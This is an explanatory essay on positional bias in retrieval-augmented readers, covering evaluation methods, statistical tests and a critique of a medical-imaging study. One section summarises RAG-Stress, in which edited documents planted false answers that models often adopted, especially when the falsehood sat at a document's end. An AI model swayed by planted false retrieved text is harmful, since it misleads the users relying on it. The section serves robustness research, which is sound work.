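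The two versions agree for all-or-nothing scores but can differ widely for partial scores. Suppose a report's F1 rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5. The report counts as a success both times, so the threshold version shows no change, while the points version shows a gain of 0.2. In the points version, this report also belongs to both groups, because it started above zero and below a perfect score. Since the groups can overlap, accuracy alone no longer gives their sizes. For the X-ray results of MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model, the all-or-nothing formula gives 65.3% with retrieval, while the actual figure is 66.33%.

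### How layouts become uneven

Ranking by relevance is the most obvious cause. In the InfoSeek sample, the highest-ranked gold passage was at each of PreFLMR's top ten ranks for about 25 questions on average, and at each rank from 11 to 50 for about 2.5. These averages do not show how often that passage was at rank one, which matters most for a reader that copies from slot 0.

Experimenters can also choose the position themselves. In their chest X-ray test, Jung and Wang always put the true report in the middle of the retrieved ones. The weighted average is then just the accuracy for that position, so the scores don't show how the same readers would do with the true report first or last.

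A retriever may also favour documents that mention the relevant fact in a particular place. Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, studied this in CLIP and related models, which represent images and texts as vectors so that they can be matched. To separate a preference for a position from the fact that some positions usually hold better information, they cut each caption into six segments, masked all but one, and moved that segment through all six positions. The words stayed the same, so any change in retrieval came from the position.

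In Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for longer captions, every segment worked best at the beginning. Given only a caption's first segment, the model ranked the correct image first for 58.1% of captions when the segment stayed at the beginning and for 27.8% when it moved to the end. The first segment was also the most informative of the six when Wu and Albreiki compared them in the same position, so the model might have learned where captions put their main content. To test this, they trained another version on captions with shuffled sentences. Its accuracy still fell from 58.1% to 38.2%, which suggests that the usual order of captions explains only part of the preference.

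The results for images are harder to explain by content, because the preference for certain positions does not follow the most informative part of the image. Wu and Albreiki cut each image into seven segments and found that the central one was the most informative. But for five of the seven, Long-CLIP did best when the segment was near the beginning or end of the image, especially the beginning.

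Text retrievers show similar preferences. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) compared pairs of documents with the same evidence sentence at the beginning or the end, and the retrievers tended to score the document higher when the evidence came at the beginning. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, the preferred part of the document followed the training data in all eight models. According to earlier work they review, keyword search and rerankers that read the question and document together are more robust, while ColBERT-style retrievers share the weakness. PreFLMR is a ColBERT-style retriever, but this does not establish how strong its preference is.

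Such a preference could affect slots as well as locations. Suppose two articles on churches each name the architect, one in the opening sentence and one near the end, and each is the gold passage for a different question. A retriever that favours early text would tend to rank the first article higher for its question than the second for its own. Gold passages in slot 0 would then be unusually likely to have the answer near the beginning. A reader could score well on slot 0 because of the slot, the answer's location in the passage, or both.

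Writing conventions add to the imbalance. News articles usually put the most important facts first, and in MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries that many retrievers train on, the relevant text is mostly near the beginning of documents. Automatically generated questions can be just as uneven. Yu and colleagues had a language model write questions about the beginning, middle and end of each article, then kept those that three rerankers clearly matched to the intended part. Of the 481,236 remaining questions, 70% concerned the beginning, 13% the middle and 17% the end. They corrected this by drawing equal numbers from each part. A benchmark built this way without that correction would strongly favour a reader that looks only at openings.

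### What benchmarks report about evidence position

Applying the weighted average to a real benchmark requires the share of questions with evidence at each position. Many benchmarks built on multi-page documents mark the page that contains the answer, so these shares would be easy to calculate, but few include the full distribution.

*Hierarchical multimodal transformers for Multi-Page DocVQA* (Tito, Karatzas and Valveny, 2022) introduced MP-DocVQA, a dataset of 46,176 questions about scanned business documents. The questions were originally about single pages, and the dataset adds the surrounding pages, up to a total of 20. For longer documents, it includes a random set of 20 pages that contains the one with the answer. The dataset statistics show how long the documents are, but not how many answers are on each page. About 14% of the questions concern one-page documents, so at least 14%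 of the answers must be on page 1. Even if answers were equally likely on every page of a document, low page numbers would have more of them, because only the longer documents have high-numbered pages.

Tito and colleagues break down their scores by the page that holds the answer. T5, a text model, answered 59.0% of the questions correctly when given only the right page and 41.8% when given all the pages joined together. The breakdown showed that T5 did well on questions whose answers fell within its limited input and could not answer the rest. The average alone would have suggested that T5 was somewhat worse on long documents wherever the answer appeared.

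Descriptions of other benchmarks do not give these shares. *VL-DocIR* (2026) sorts questions by whether the evidence is on one page, on neighbouring pages, far apart in the same document or in several documents. These categories do not show where in a document the evidence is, since neighbouring pages can be at the beginning or the end. In DUDE, a collection of about 5,000 documents, evidence pages are marked only for questions whose answers appear word for word, as *LAD-RAG* (2025) notes. *Sculpting the Vector Space* (2026) describes the evidence in MMLongBench-Doc, whose documents average 47.5 pages, as spread across "various locations", which is reassuring but too vague to calculate the shares.

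*PDF-MVQA* (2024) breaks down its 262,928 questions by document section, and most concern the methods and results. A model that favoured the first page would do badly on these questions but might do well on news. For text, *Leave No Document Behind* (2024) shows an example from the LongBench benchmark in which only the first of many passages contains the evidence, but one example cannot establish how common this is.

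Even careful page labels can miss a second copy of the answer. Reviewers for *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, checked 150 cases from the outputs of three models and found 16 in which the marked evidence covered the answer but another page also supported it. A question labeled with a late answer page may therefore also be answerable from another page, and a count based on labels alone would put such questions in the wrong group.

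## Tests that detect answers which depend on position

An evaluator who knows where each question's evidence lies can compute accuracy separately for each position. Jung and Wang use this method, called stratification by position, which requires no new runs of the reader. It shows the positions at which the reader scores well on a particular benchmark, but not why, because the questions may be easier at some positions.

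Running the reader without any passages is a partial check. Yu and colleagues did this for a version of SQuAD that groups questions by where the answer appears in the passage. If one group scores higher even without passages, memory explains some of its advantage. The check doesn't detect other differences between groups, such as passages that are harder to read or that contain more names that could be mistaken for the answer. To rule those out, the experimenter has to ask the same question with its evidence in different places.

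### Shuffling and moving passages

The test that needs the least computation is to randomly shuffle each question's passages once and run the reader again. If accuracy falls, the original score depended partly on the order of the passages. *Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on text-only question answering with five retrieved passages. For a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, shuffling lowered accuracy from 42.1% to 36.4% on questions that people had typed into Google. Accuracy fell by 2.3 and 4.8 points on two other datasets.

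A single shuffle doesn't show which slots the reader favours or which answers depend on them, and the score still includes some answers that are correct only because of position. Reader B in the previous section copied from slot 0 for half of the questions. Random order removed the benefit of the retriever's ranking, but the gold passage was still in slot 0 for a fifth of the questions, so copying accounted for 10 points of its 30% score. Averaging over many shuffles gives a more precise estimate of the score but doesn't remove those 10 points.

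In a rotation test, researchers put the gold passage in each slot in turn and ask the same question each time. This gives an accuracy for each slot and, for each question, a list of the slots where the reader answers correctly. The number of runs grows with the number of slots, so researchers often test only some of them. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the gold passage in five of 20 slots, including the first and the last. Testing every possible order is practical only for short lists. Five passages have 120 orders, all of which Zhang and colleagues tested, but ten passages have more than 3.6 million.

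The experimenter also has to decide how to arrange the distractors when the gold passage moves. If the whole list rotates, a different distractor comes first each time, and an unusually persuasive one may cause a wrong answer in one slot but not in others. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) reduces this effect by averaging over ten randomized runs. The gold-position test of Jieyuan Liu and colleagues limits it by keeping the distractors in a fixed order. Neither method can distinguish a model that copies by position from one that reads late passages less reliably, or show whether an answer changed because the gold passage left slot 0 or because a distractor took its place.

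Shuffling only the distractors helps separate these two events. The gold passage stays where it is, so a change in the answer must come from the other passages. Zhang and colleagues did this with 1,000 questions and the ordinary Llama 3 8B, and measured how often reordering the distractors produced a wrong answer. The rate was 50.8% with the gold passage first, 71.4% with it second and 84.4% with it last. These rates may include questions that the model gets wrong in every order, but Zhang and colleagues report that answers varied substantially even with the gold passage first. A model that only copied from the first position would have given the same answer to a question in every order, so Llama 3 8B was not always doing that.

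The same shuffle can show where wrong answers come from when the gold passage is in a late slot. If the wrong answer changes to match whichever distractor is in slot 0, the reader is answering by position. If it matches the same distractor wherever that passage is placed, the passage's content is the more likely cause.

### Changing what the passages contain

Removing the gold passage shows which questions the reader can answer without it. The experimenter can replace it with another distractor, which keeps the prompt about the same length, or remove all the passages to measure memory alone. The two versions can give different results, because a distractor may mislead a reader that would have answered correctly from memory.

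Adding a second copy of the answer tests whether a reader uses evidence outside its favoured slot. The test is more informative when the first gold passage is in slot 9 and the second is added in slot 0. A reader that copies from slot 0 then goes from wrong to right, while a careful reader has already found the answer in slot 9. In the reverse order, neither reader should gain much from the second copy, because both already have the answer from slot 0. Repetition might also make an answer more convincing wherever the copies are, so the experimenter should also measure the gain from a second copy when both copies are in unfavoured slots.

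Replacing the true answer in a passage with a false one tests whether the reader's output follows that passage. If the passage now names Antonio Vivaldi as the architect and the reader's answer changes from Barluzzi to Vivaldi, the name came from that passage. A reader that relies on the passage's content regardless of position would also answer "Vivaldi". To detect a positional heuristic, the experimenter has to repeat the edit with the passage in several slots, or with the name in several places within the passage, and check whether the reader gives the false answer more often in some positions.

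The table shows how three idealized readers would respond to these changes to a list of ten passages. The second reader has every answer in memory, while the third has no useful memory and takes its answer from whichever passage matches the photograph.

| Change to the prompt | Copies from slot 0 | Answers from memory | Reads every passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold passage moves from slot 0 to slot 9 | Right, then wrong | Right both times | Right both times |
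| Distractors change order, gold in slot 0 | Right every time | Right every time | Right every time |
| Distractors change order, gold in slot 9 | Wrong in varying ways | Right every time | Right every time |
| A distractor replaces the gold passage | Wrong | Right | Declines or guesses |
| A second gold passage in slot 0 joins one in slot 9 | Wrong, then right | Right both times | Right both times |
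| Gold passage in slot 0 now gives a false answer | False answer | True answer | False answer |
| Gold passage in slot 9 now gives a false answer | A distractor's answer | True answer | False answer |

Moving the gold passage identifies the first reader but doesn't distinguish the other two. Putting a false answer in slot 9 distinguishes all three, because each responds differently. Real readers mix these behaviours, often within one benchmark, so experimenters have to estimate how often each response occurs.

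### Counting answers that hold in every slot

Suppose an experimenter asks 100 questions five times each, with the gold passage in a different slot each time, and gets these results.

| Number of questions | Slots in which the reader is right |
|---|---|
| 30 | All five |
| 25 | Slot 0 only |
| 15 | Slots 0, 1 and 2 |
| 10 | Slots 3 and 4 |
| 20 | None |

Adding up the rows gives an accuracy of 70% in slot 0, 45% in slots 1 and 2, and 40% in slots 3 and 4. There are three common ways to summarize such results. Let *y*(*i*, *s*) be 1 if the reader answers question *i* correctly with the gold passage in slot *s*, and 0 otherwise, with *n* questions and *k* slots.

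- Mean accuracy is the sum of all the *y*(*i*, *s*) divided by *nk*. Here it is 48%.
- Worst-case accuracy is the accuracy in the slot where the reader does worst. Here it is 40%.
- All-orders-correct accuracy is the share of questions for which *y*(*i*, *s*) is 1 in every slot. Here it is 30%.

All-orders-correct accuracy can't exceed worst-case accuracy, which can't exceed mean accuracy. A large gap between mean and worst-case accuracy means that accuracy is much lower in some slots than in others. Worst-case and all-orders-correct accuracy differ when the reader fails on different questions in different slots.

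Slot averages hide changes in the answers to individual questions. Accuracy falls by 30 points between slot 0 and slot 4, but 40 answers go from right to wrong and 10 go from wrong to right. Of the 70 answers correct in slot 0, 40 fail in at least one other slot and 25 fail in every other slot.

In an extreme case, two readers could both score 50% in every slot, one by getting the same half of the questions right each time and the other by getting a different, random half right each time. A breakdown by slot shows no position effect for either reader. However, the first has an all-orders-correct accuracy of 50%, while the second would be right in all five slots for only about 3% of the questions. For Reader B, which copies half the time, this measure gives 20% instead of the 30% from shuffling, because no copied answer is right in all five slots. The test has to require correct answers as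 well as consistent ones, because a reader that gives the same wrong answer in every order is perfectly consistent.

*MMBench* (2023) is a multiple-choice test of vision-language models that rotates the answer options instead of retrieved passages. Its standard score gives a model credit for a question only if it picks the right answer in every rotation. Under this rule, the score of OpenFlamingo v2, an early open model, fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, and that of GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, fell by 10.8 points to 74.3%.

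Newer models also lose points when they must answer correctly in every rotation of the options. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) compared the three kinds of score on MMSI-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about spatial relations across several images. GPT-5 scored 41.9% with the options in their original order, 41.4% on average over the rotations, and 26.1% when every rotation had to be right. The original order gave it almost no advantage, but more than a third of its average score came from questions it got right in only some rotations. For the smaller GPT-5-nano, the three scores were 31.3%, 29.2% and 9.8%.

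All-orders-correct accuracy gets stricter with more orders, even for a reader with no positional preference. If a reader has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly and its errors are independent across orders, it will be right in all five orders for 59% of questions and in all ten for 35%. Scores from lists of different lengths are therefore not comparable. *MangaUB* (2024), a benchmark of comics with up to seven answer options, adds a more lenient score for its longer questions, based on the model's most frequent answer. In the worked example above, a majority rule would count the 15 questions with three right answers out of five as correct, although the reader fails on them whenever the gold passage is in slot 3 or 4.

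### Shuffled images in multi-image benchmarks

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*, applied several of these measures to multi-image prompts. They selected tasks where image order should not matter, such as spotting differences or counting objects, from four benchmarks and ran each model several times, shuffling the images each time. They recorded each model's lowest, average and highest accuracy, and the share of questions on which its best and worst runs gave conflicting answers.

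In a first comparison, the conflict rate was nearly 30% for most of the open models and about 25% for GPT-4o. The table shows results for five open models on BLINK, one of the benchmarks.

| Model | Lowest accuracy | Average accuracy | Highest accuracy | Conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics2 | 43.26% | 46.93% | 48.68% | 41.55% |
| InternVL2 | 38.81% | 40.45% | 43.74% | 30.18% |
| VILA | 45.93% | 48.59% | 51.42% | 25.33% |
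| Mantis | 48.34% | 49.24% | 51.52% | 28.35% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | 49.34% | 52.40% | 55.43% | 31.89% |

Idefics2's accuracy differed by only 5.4 points between its best and worst runs, but more than 40% of its answers changed. Most of the changes cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. From the three accuracy columns alone, Idefics2 would have seemed about as stable as the other models, although it had the most conflicts.

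Shuffling did not show which positions the models handled well, so Tian and colleagues built a second test. They took a standard collection of questions about single images, grouped the images that shared a question, and asked the model to list an answer for each image. A prompt might contain ten photographs and ask how many cats are in each. They collected 1,000 such examples for each of four lengths, from 5 to 20 images, and added four shuffled versions of every example.

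The open models generally did best on the last images. With ten images, OpenFlamingo answered correctly for 51.8% of images placed first and 59.7% of those placed last. With 20 images, the figures were 36.8% and 50.2%, and guessing would have scored 34.5%. GPT-4o did better on images at either end than on those in the middle.

This is good evidence that position affects how well these models process images, but only indirect evidence about copying. Every image in the test needs an answer, so there are no distractors and the model never has to choose which image to use. The format also requires the model to keep its list of answers aligned with the images. If it skips the fourth photograph, all of its later answers may be one place out, even if it recognized every cat.

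Tian and colleagues also tested a possible cause, the usual causal mask, which lets later images draw on earlier ones but not the reverse. When they let all the images attend to each other, or each only to itself, accuracy became more even across positions but fell overall, probably because the models had not been trained that way. Their compromise, SoFA, mixes causal and two-way attention between images in every second layer, in proportions chosen for each task with a small validation set. It reduced Idefics2's conflicts on BLINK from 41.55% to 12.36% and raised its average accuracy from 46.93% to 48.63%.

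### Comparing the same questions statistically

A difference in accuracy between two arrangements may be due to chance, and a test for this should account for the fact that both arrangements use the same questions. Suppose a reader answers 300 of 500 questions correctly with the gold passage in slot 0 and 291 with it in slot 9, so accuracy falls from 60.0% to 58.2%. If these results came from two separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.1 points, and a 1.8-point drop would be very little evidence that position matters.

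But suppose 12 answers went from right to wrong, 3 went from wrong to right and the other 485 did not change. The standard error of the paired difference, computed question by question, is then only about 0.8 points. According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), pairing reduces uncertainty whenever the two sets of scores are positively correlated across questions. Scores from the same reader on slightly different prompts are usually strongly correlated.

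McNemar's test uses only the answers that changed. If position made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the exact version of the test gives

*p* = 2 × [C(*b* + *c*, 0) + C(*b* + *c*, 1) + … + C(*b* + *c*, *m*)] / 2^(*b* + *c*)

where *m* is the smaller of *b* and *c*, and C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *N*. For 12 losses and 3 gains, *p* is 0.035, so a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 28 experiments.

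The paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by simulation. It draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference in accuracy between the two arrangements for that sample. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. Each time a question is drawn, all of its answers must be included. Running 50 questions in ten orders each produces 500 answers, but these contain much less information than answers to 500 separate questions, so treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

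The bootstrap also works for scores with partial credit, such as F1, but it can mislead when few answers change. Suppose 5 of 500 answers go from right to wrong and none improve. A bootstrap sample shows no drop only if it misses all five, which happens less than 1% of the time, so the two-sided *p* is about 0.013. McNemar's exact test gives 0.0625, the chance that five coin tosses all land the same way. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, used the exact test for this reason. Half of its 114 comparisons had 18 or fewer changed answers, and 20 of them had fewer than 10.

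The exact McNemar test is slightly less likely to detect a real effect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated effects that an ideal test would detect 80% of the time. The bootstrap and the ordinary McNemar test detected about 79% of them, and the exact version detected about three percentage points fewer.

Failing to detect an effect with these tests does not prove that position has no effect. When Jieyuan Liu and colleagues added a second gold passage in slot 9 to the one in slot 0, accuracy rose by 2.9 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 6.3. They describe this as an upper limit on the benefit, not as evidence that there is none.

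Chance inflates the gap between the best and worst slots, because the experimenter picks the two slots after seeing the results. Suppose position has no effect, but 10% of answers differ between any two arrangements, with gains and losses equally likely. With 500 questions and five slots, the best slot would still beat the worst by about 2.3 points on average. Li and colleagues used 500 questions in each language and found English gaps from 2.1 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 6.8 points for the smallest model they tested. The smaller gaps could be entirely due to chance.

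Repeating some prompts unchanged is a useful control. Jieyuan Liu and colleagues always chose the most probable next token, yet only 96.6% of the answers remained identical after they upgraded a software library. If a few percent of answers change for such reasons, an experimenter should not attribute a similar percentage of changes to position.

### Moving evidence within a passage

Moving a sentence within a passage can damage its meaning, because the sentence may depend on earlier ones. An experimenter could then mistake the effect of damaged text for an effect of position.

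*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the worst of this by moving a complete statement. Its example passage has one sentence about the founding of the fictional Aster Institute in Northbridge in 1984, and two background sentences about the institute's first building and original teaching program. The founding sentence can come first, second or last. When it comes last, however, the passage opens with a building before naming its owner. An experimenter can ask people to answer from each version, and discard the passages that those people find harder to understand after the move.

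*RAG-Stress* is a text-only study of what happens when retrieved evidence is wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested fifteen systems: seven large models available through online services, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four models trained to use search engines. They first recorded which questions each system answered correctly without documents. Then they edited one statement in the relevant document to support a false answer of the same type, for example by changing Northbridge to Southbridge.

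They placed the statement near the beginning, middle or end of the document and kept the order of the documents fixed, so the main experiment tests the statement's position within a document, not the document's position among the others. They also tested each system under each of two instructions. The strict instruction was to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. The soft instruction was to prefer the system's own knowledge when a document contradicted well-known facts.

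The main measure is the share of initially correct answers that the system replaced with the false one. Zhou and colleagues also measured accuracy on all the questions when unedited, correct evidence was placed in the same three locations. The table gives averages over the fifteen systems on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions.

| Instruction | Location of the answer | Accuracy with correct evidence | Adoption of the false answer |
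|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Beginning | 84.9% | 31.4% |
| Strict | Middle | 85.0% | 30.3% |
| Strict | End | 86.1% | 37.0% |
| Soft | Beginning | 84.9% | 20.0% |
| Soft | Middle | 86.0% | 19.2% |
| Soft | End | 84.9% | 24.1% |

Under the strict instruction, average accuracy with correct evidence varied by 1.2 points across the three locations, while adoption of the false answer varied by 6.7 points. Adoption was also highest at the end and lowest in the middle on the two other general datasets. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the adoption rates under this instruction were 41.3% at the end, 35.8% at the beginning and 32.8% in the middle. On SearchQA, they were 35.0%, 29.3% and 26.9%, in the same order.

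Some systems did not follow the averages. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.6 adopted the false answer on TriviaQA between 19.9% and 20.7% of the time in each of the three locations. When the evidence was correct, some systems' accuracy changed by several points, but in different directions, so the changes largely cancelled out in the average.

The averages over fifteen systems have no confidence intervals, but a smaller paired test with 300 questions and two models supports the effect at the end. Under the strict instruction, adoption was 10.9 and 9.6 points higher at the end than in the middle, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. It was also about 7 points higher at the end than at the beginning. The differences between beginning and middle could be due to chance, as could all the differences under the soft instruction.

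Two further checks concern the edits themselves. Human reviewers examined 1,000 edited passages, and 88.1% met all their criteria, including fluent text and clear support for the false answer. In a separate experiment with 500 questions and two small models, at most 0.3% of answers matched the false answer when the evidence was correct, compared with 50% to 65% after the edit. The models were therefore taking the false answer from the edited text.

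That separate experiment also moved the whole edited document between slots. Under the strict instruction, Qwen3-8B adopted the false answer 11.6 points more often when the document came last than when it came first. For Llama 3 8B the difference was 3.8 points, and its interval included zero.

### Why steady accuracy can miss a positional preference

Correct evidence usually matches the answer a capable model would give without it, so moving the evidence has little effect on accuracy. A false answer in the document conflicts with the model's own answer, so the response shows which one the model followed. This probably explains much of the contrast in *RAG-Stress*, but the two measures also cover different questions, because adoption is measured only on those the system first answered correctly.

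If accuracy drops when only the position of the evidence changes, the answers depend on position. But the reader may still give more weight to evidence in some places than in others even if accuracy stays level.

The adoption rates measure which text would sway a system if that text were wrong. This matters for a retrieval system that may encounter errors or deliberate falsehoods, but the rates don't measure whether position inflated a benchmark score. Nor do they show that the systems' correct answers depended on where the text happened to be. The systems had already answered all of these questions correctly without documents, and many of the answers would stay correct if the text were moved.

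To measure that inflation, an experimenter can run the gold-position test and report results separately for the questions that the reader gets wrong without any passages. Suppose a reader can answer 70% of a benchmark from memory, however the passages are arranged, and moving the gold passage from first to last lowers its accuracy on the remaining 30% by 20 points. Its overall accuracy falls by only 6 points, less than a third of the drop on the questions where it needs the retrieved passage.

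## The argument that many successes are coincidences of position

Jung and Wang do not move any evidence. They infer positional coincidences from measurements of attention, wording and accuracy, in four steps:

1. Retrieved text lowers both the amount and the sharpness of a reader's attention to the image.
2. Both measures look the same in successes and in cases where retrieval spoiled a correct answer, so better use of the image does not explain the successes.
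3. The reader's output shares most wording with the last part of the retrieved document.
4. Accuracy is highest when the evidence lies only in the last fifth of the document.

They conclude that readers often copy from the end of a document, and that many answers are correct only because the evidence happened to be there.

| Observation | Readers |
|---|---|
| Less attention to the image, and less sharp | MedGemma-4B, Qwen2.5-VL |
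| Same attention in successes and spoiled answers | Qwen2.5-VL |
| Most overlap with the end of the document | MedGemma-4B, CheXagent-8B |
| Highest accuracy with evidence at the end | MedGemma-4B, CheXagent-8B |

No reader appears in all four rows. Jung and Wang test the medical models MedGemma and CheXagent on a public set of chest X-rays and reports from Indiana University. For each X-ray, a retriever picks similar reports from all the reports in the set. The prompt contains five reports, with the patient's own report third, and the score is the F1 between the findings in the reader's output and those in the true report.

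A reader that copied the patient's own report in full would therefore score about 100%. MedGemma's average rose only from 63.76% without retrieval to 66.33% with it, and CheXagent's fell from 65.51% to 64.56%. If these readers copy, they copy only part of the patient's own report or often copy from another patient's.

### Attention to the image

A reader computes the first word of its answer from the last token of the prompt. Jung and Wang measure how this token divides its attention. Let *A*(*i*) be the weight it gives to token *i*, with all the weights adding up to 1. Visual attention mass is the sum over the image tokens:

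*M* = Σ *A*(*i*)

Visual attention sharpness describes how concentrated that attention is within the image. With *N* image tokens and *p*(*i*) = *A*(*i*)/*M*, it is

*S* = 1 − [−Σ *p*(*i*) log *p*(*i*)] / log *N*

Sharpness is 0 when visual attention is even across the image and 1 when it all falls on one patch. If an image has four patches that receive 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the visual attention, sharpness is 0.32.

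Adding text almost always lowers *M*, because the attention weights must add up to 1. If a prompt has 256 image tokens and 100 text tokens, all with equal weight, the image receives 72% of the attention. With another 1,000 text tokens it receives 19%, even though the reader still weights all tokens equally. Jung and Wang acknowledge this dilution and rely more on the drop in sharpness, which dilution alone cannot produce.

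Other researchers have seen the same thing in general-purpose readers. *When RAG Hurts* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that retrieved text reduced attention to the image by 12.1% to 41.1%, depending on the model, and shifted the remaining attention towards irrelevant parts of the image. The first step of the argument is therefore fairly secure as a description of attention.

It describes what the reader knows about the image much less reliably. The last token may hardly attend to the image and still have plenty of information about it, because it can receive that information through other tokens. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens in LLaVA models to see which blocked connections made the answers worse. Image information first entered the question tokens, in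 the lower and middle layers, and reached the last token from there.

Attention is also a poor predictor of which parts of an X-ray affect MedGemma-4B's answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, hid each of 256 patches of an X-ray in turn and recorded how far the model's answer shifted. Across 474 X-rays, the correlation between a patch's attention and its effect on the answer was −0.098, so patches with a larger effect tended to receive slightly less attention. On a second dataset the correlation was 0.061. These prompts had no retrieved text, but the result makes it hard to conclude from less sharply focused attention that a model has stopped using the image.

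Removing the image is a more direct test of blindness. LLaVA-RAD, another medical model that Sadanandan and Behzadan examined, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, which is good evidence that it barely uses the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, still used the image in the InfoSeek test of Jieyuan Liu and colleagues, where removing it lowered accuracy even with the gold passage in the prompt. That result is evidence against Jung and Wang's claim that the visual input is effectively blinded whenever a reader receives retrieved text.

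### Similar attention in successes and failures

Jung and Wang found no statistical difference in mass or sharpness between Qwen2.5-VL's successes with retrieval and the answers that retrieval made wrong. They infer that visual processing does not drive the successes.

The same observation could mean that these measures don't capture what separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Zhining Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language models without retrieval, using images in which people had marked the region containing the answer. The models' deeper layers attended strongly to this region whether the final answer was right or wrong. The researchers concluded that the models had often seen the evidence even when they answered wrongly. Jung and Wang also find similar attention in both cases, but conclude that the models were blind in both. Similar attention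 alone doesn't show which interpretation is correct.

The difference may arise at a point the attention measures miss. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten vision-language models pictures such as a blue banana and asked for the colour. The models' internal states encoded the blue about equally strongly whether they went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". The degree to which the final layer favoured one word over the other predicted the answer.

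They also copied internal states from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one. Replacing the state of the last token changed the answer from blue to yellow in at most 1% of cases, while replacing the states of all the tokens did so in 60% to 84%. In these models, the state of the last token at the chosen layer showed little of the image's influence. Jung and Wang measure attention only at the last token, although they do so at more than one layer.

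The choice of reader is also a problem. Jung and Wang run only the FACET test on Qwen2.5-VL, whose size they give as 7 billion parameters in the main text and 3 billion in the appendix. Because the retrieved text in FACET is gender-neutral, the reader can't copy the right pronoun and must get it from the image or guess it from the profession. About 95% of the answers it got right with retrieval were also right without it. So copying can't explain the successes of the one reader for which Jung and Wang compare successes with failures.

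### Overlap with the end of the document

To find out which text the medical readers draw on, Jung and Wang compare the output with successive parts of the retrieved document, from start to end. They measure the overlap with ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the longest series of words they share in the same order, allowing gaps. The output overlaps about equally with every part of the document when the readers don't receive it, but the overlap is heavily skewed towards the end when they do.

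Jung and Wang then divide the document into five segments and compare accuracy by where the evidence lies. They count only cases whose evidence appears in a single segment, which excludes those where the reader could have taken the same finding from two places. Both MedGemma and CheXagent were most accurate when the evidence was in the last segment.

The analysis groups cases by the position of their evidence, so each segment contains different patients. The last segment has the narrowest error bars, which Jung and Wang read as a sign of more stable performance. But error bars also narrow as a group gets larger. If scores vary equally in two groups and one has four times as many cases, its error bar is half as wide. The narrow error bars may only mean that more cases have their evidence at the end.

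That would not be surprising, because radiology reports usually end with the Impression, a summary of the crucial findings. *Annotation of Chest Radiology Reports for Indexing and Retrieval* (Demner-Fushman, Shooshan and colleagues) lists the sections of the Indiana reports as Clinical Information, Comparison, Findings and Impression. *Diagnostic Captioning* (Pavlopoulos, Kougia and colleagues, 2021) also describes the Impression as the final section, and found one in 99% of usable reports, compared with 87% for Findings. *Learning to Summarize Radiology Findings* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2018) describes the Impression as central to how radiologists communicate crucial findings to other physicians.

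Jung and Wang ask their readers, "what are the primary impressions for this chest radiograph?" A reader that used this question to find the section that answers it would take most of its wording from the end of the report.

The same reader could also produce the pattern in accuracy. One report might mention an old, healed rib fracture only in an earlier segment, the Findings, while its Impression says only that there is no acute disease. A reader that answers "no acute disease" has answered sensibly, but it loses credit if the scorer expects the fracture. Another report might describe a hazy patch in the Findings and name it as pneumonia only in the Impression. The reader answers "pneumonia" and gets full credit.

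The rule that evidence must appear in only one segment may make this worse. Radiologists usually repeat an important finding in the Impression, so a finding that appears only earlier is more likely to be minor. The annotators who labeled the Indiana reports initially left out some of these details. They added 342 labels, mostly for chronic bone changes, when Demner-Fushman and colleagues compared the manual labels with those from two automatic tools. Conversely, *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) notes that some radiologists discuss possible diagnoses only in the Impression. Evidence that appears only at the end is therefore often what the question asks for.

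Jung and Wang's control answers part of this objection. If the question merely prompted readers to write in the style of an Impression, their output without retrieval should also overlap most with the end of the report, and it doesn't. The document must therefore be changing what they write. But it would do so whether a reader copies blindly from the end or looks for the Impression, so the control doesn't distinguish between the two.

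The objection also assumes that the reports in the prompts include their Impression sections. Jung and Wang say the database contains all the reports, but they do not say which sections they kept. If they kept only the Findings, it would be harder to explain a preference for the end by pointing to the question.

Another explanation for some successes is that many reports are nearly identical. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that 23.5% of the Findings sections in the Indiana set were word-for-word copies of those in other reports, mostly describing normal chests. The ten most common versions accounted for 344 of 3,337 reports. For a patient with a normal X-ray, a reader could therefore copy from almost any normal report in the prompt and be right, wherever the patient's own report was.

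The patient's own report is always third of five, so the prompt ends with another patient's report. Copying from that last report would be right only if the two patients had similar findings. In this test, a preference for the last report can't lead a model to copy the right answer from the patient's own report by coincidence. Only a preference for the end of each report could do that, and Jung and Wang's measurements of attention concern both the last report in the prompt and the end of a document.

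### How many successes the argument covers

Jung and Wang say that many successes are coincidences of position, but they do not say what share. That share cannot be calculated from the difference in accuracy between segments, because the radiologist, not an experimenter, chose where the evidence appears.

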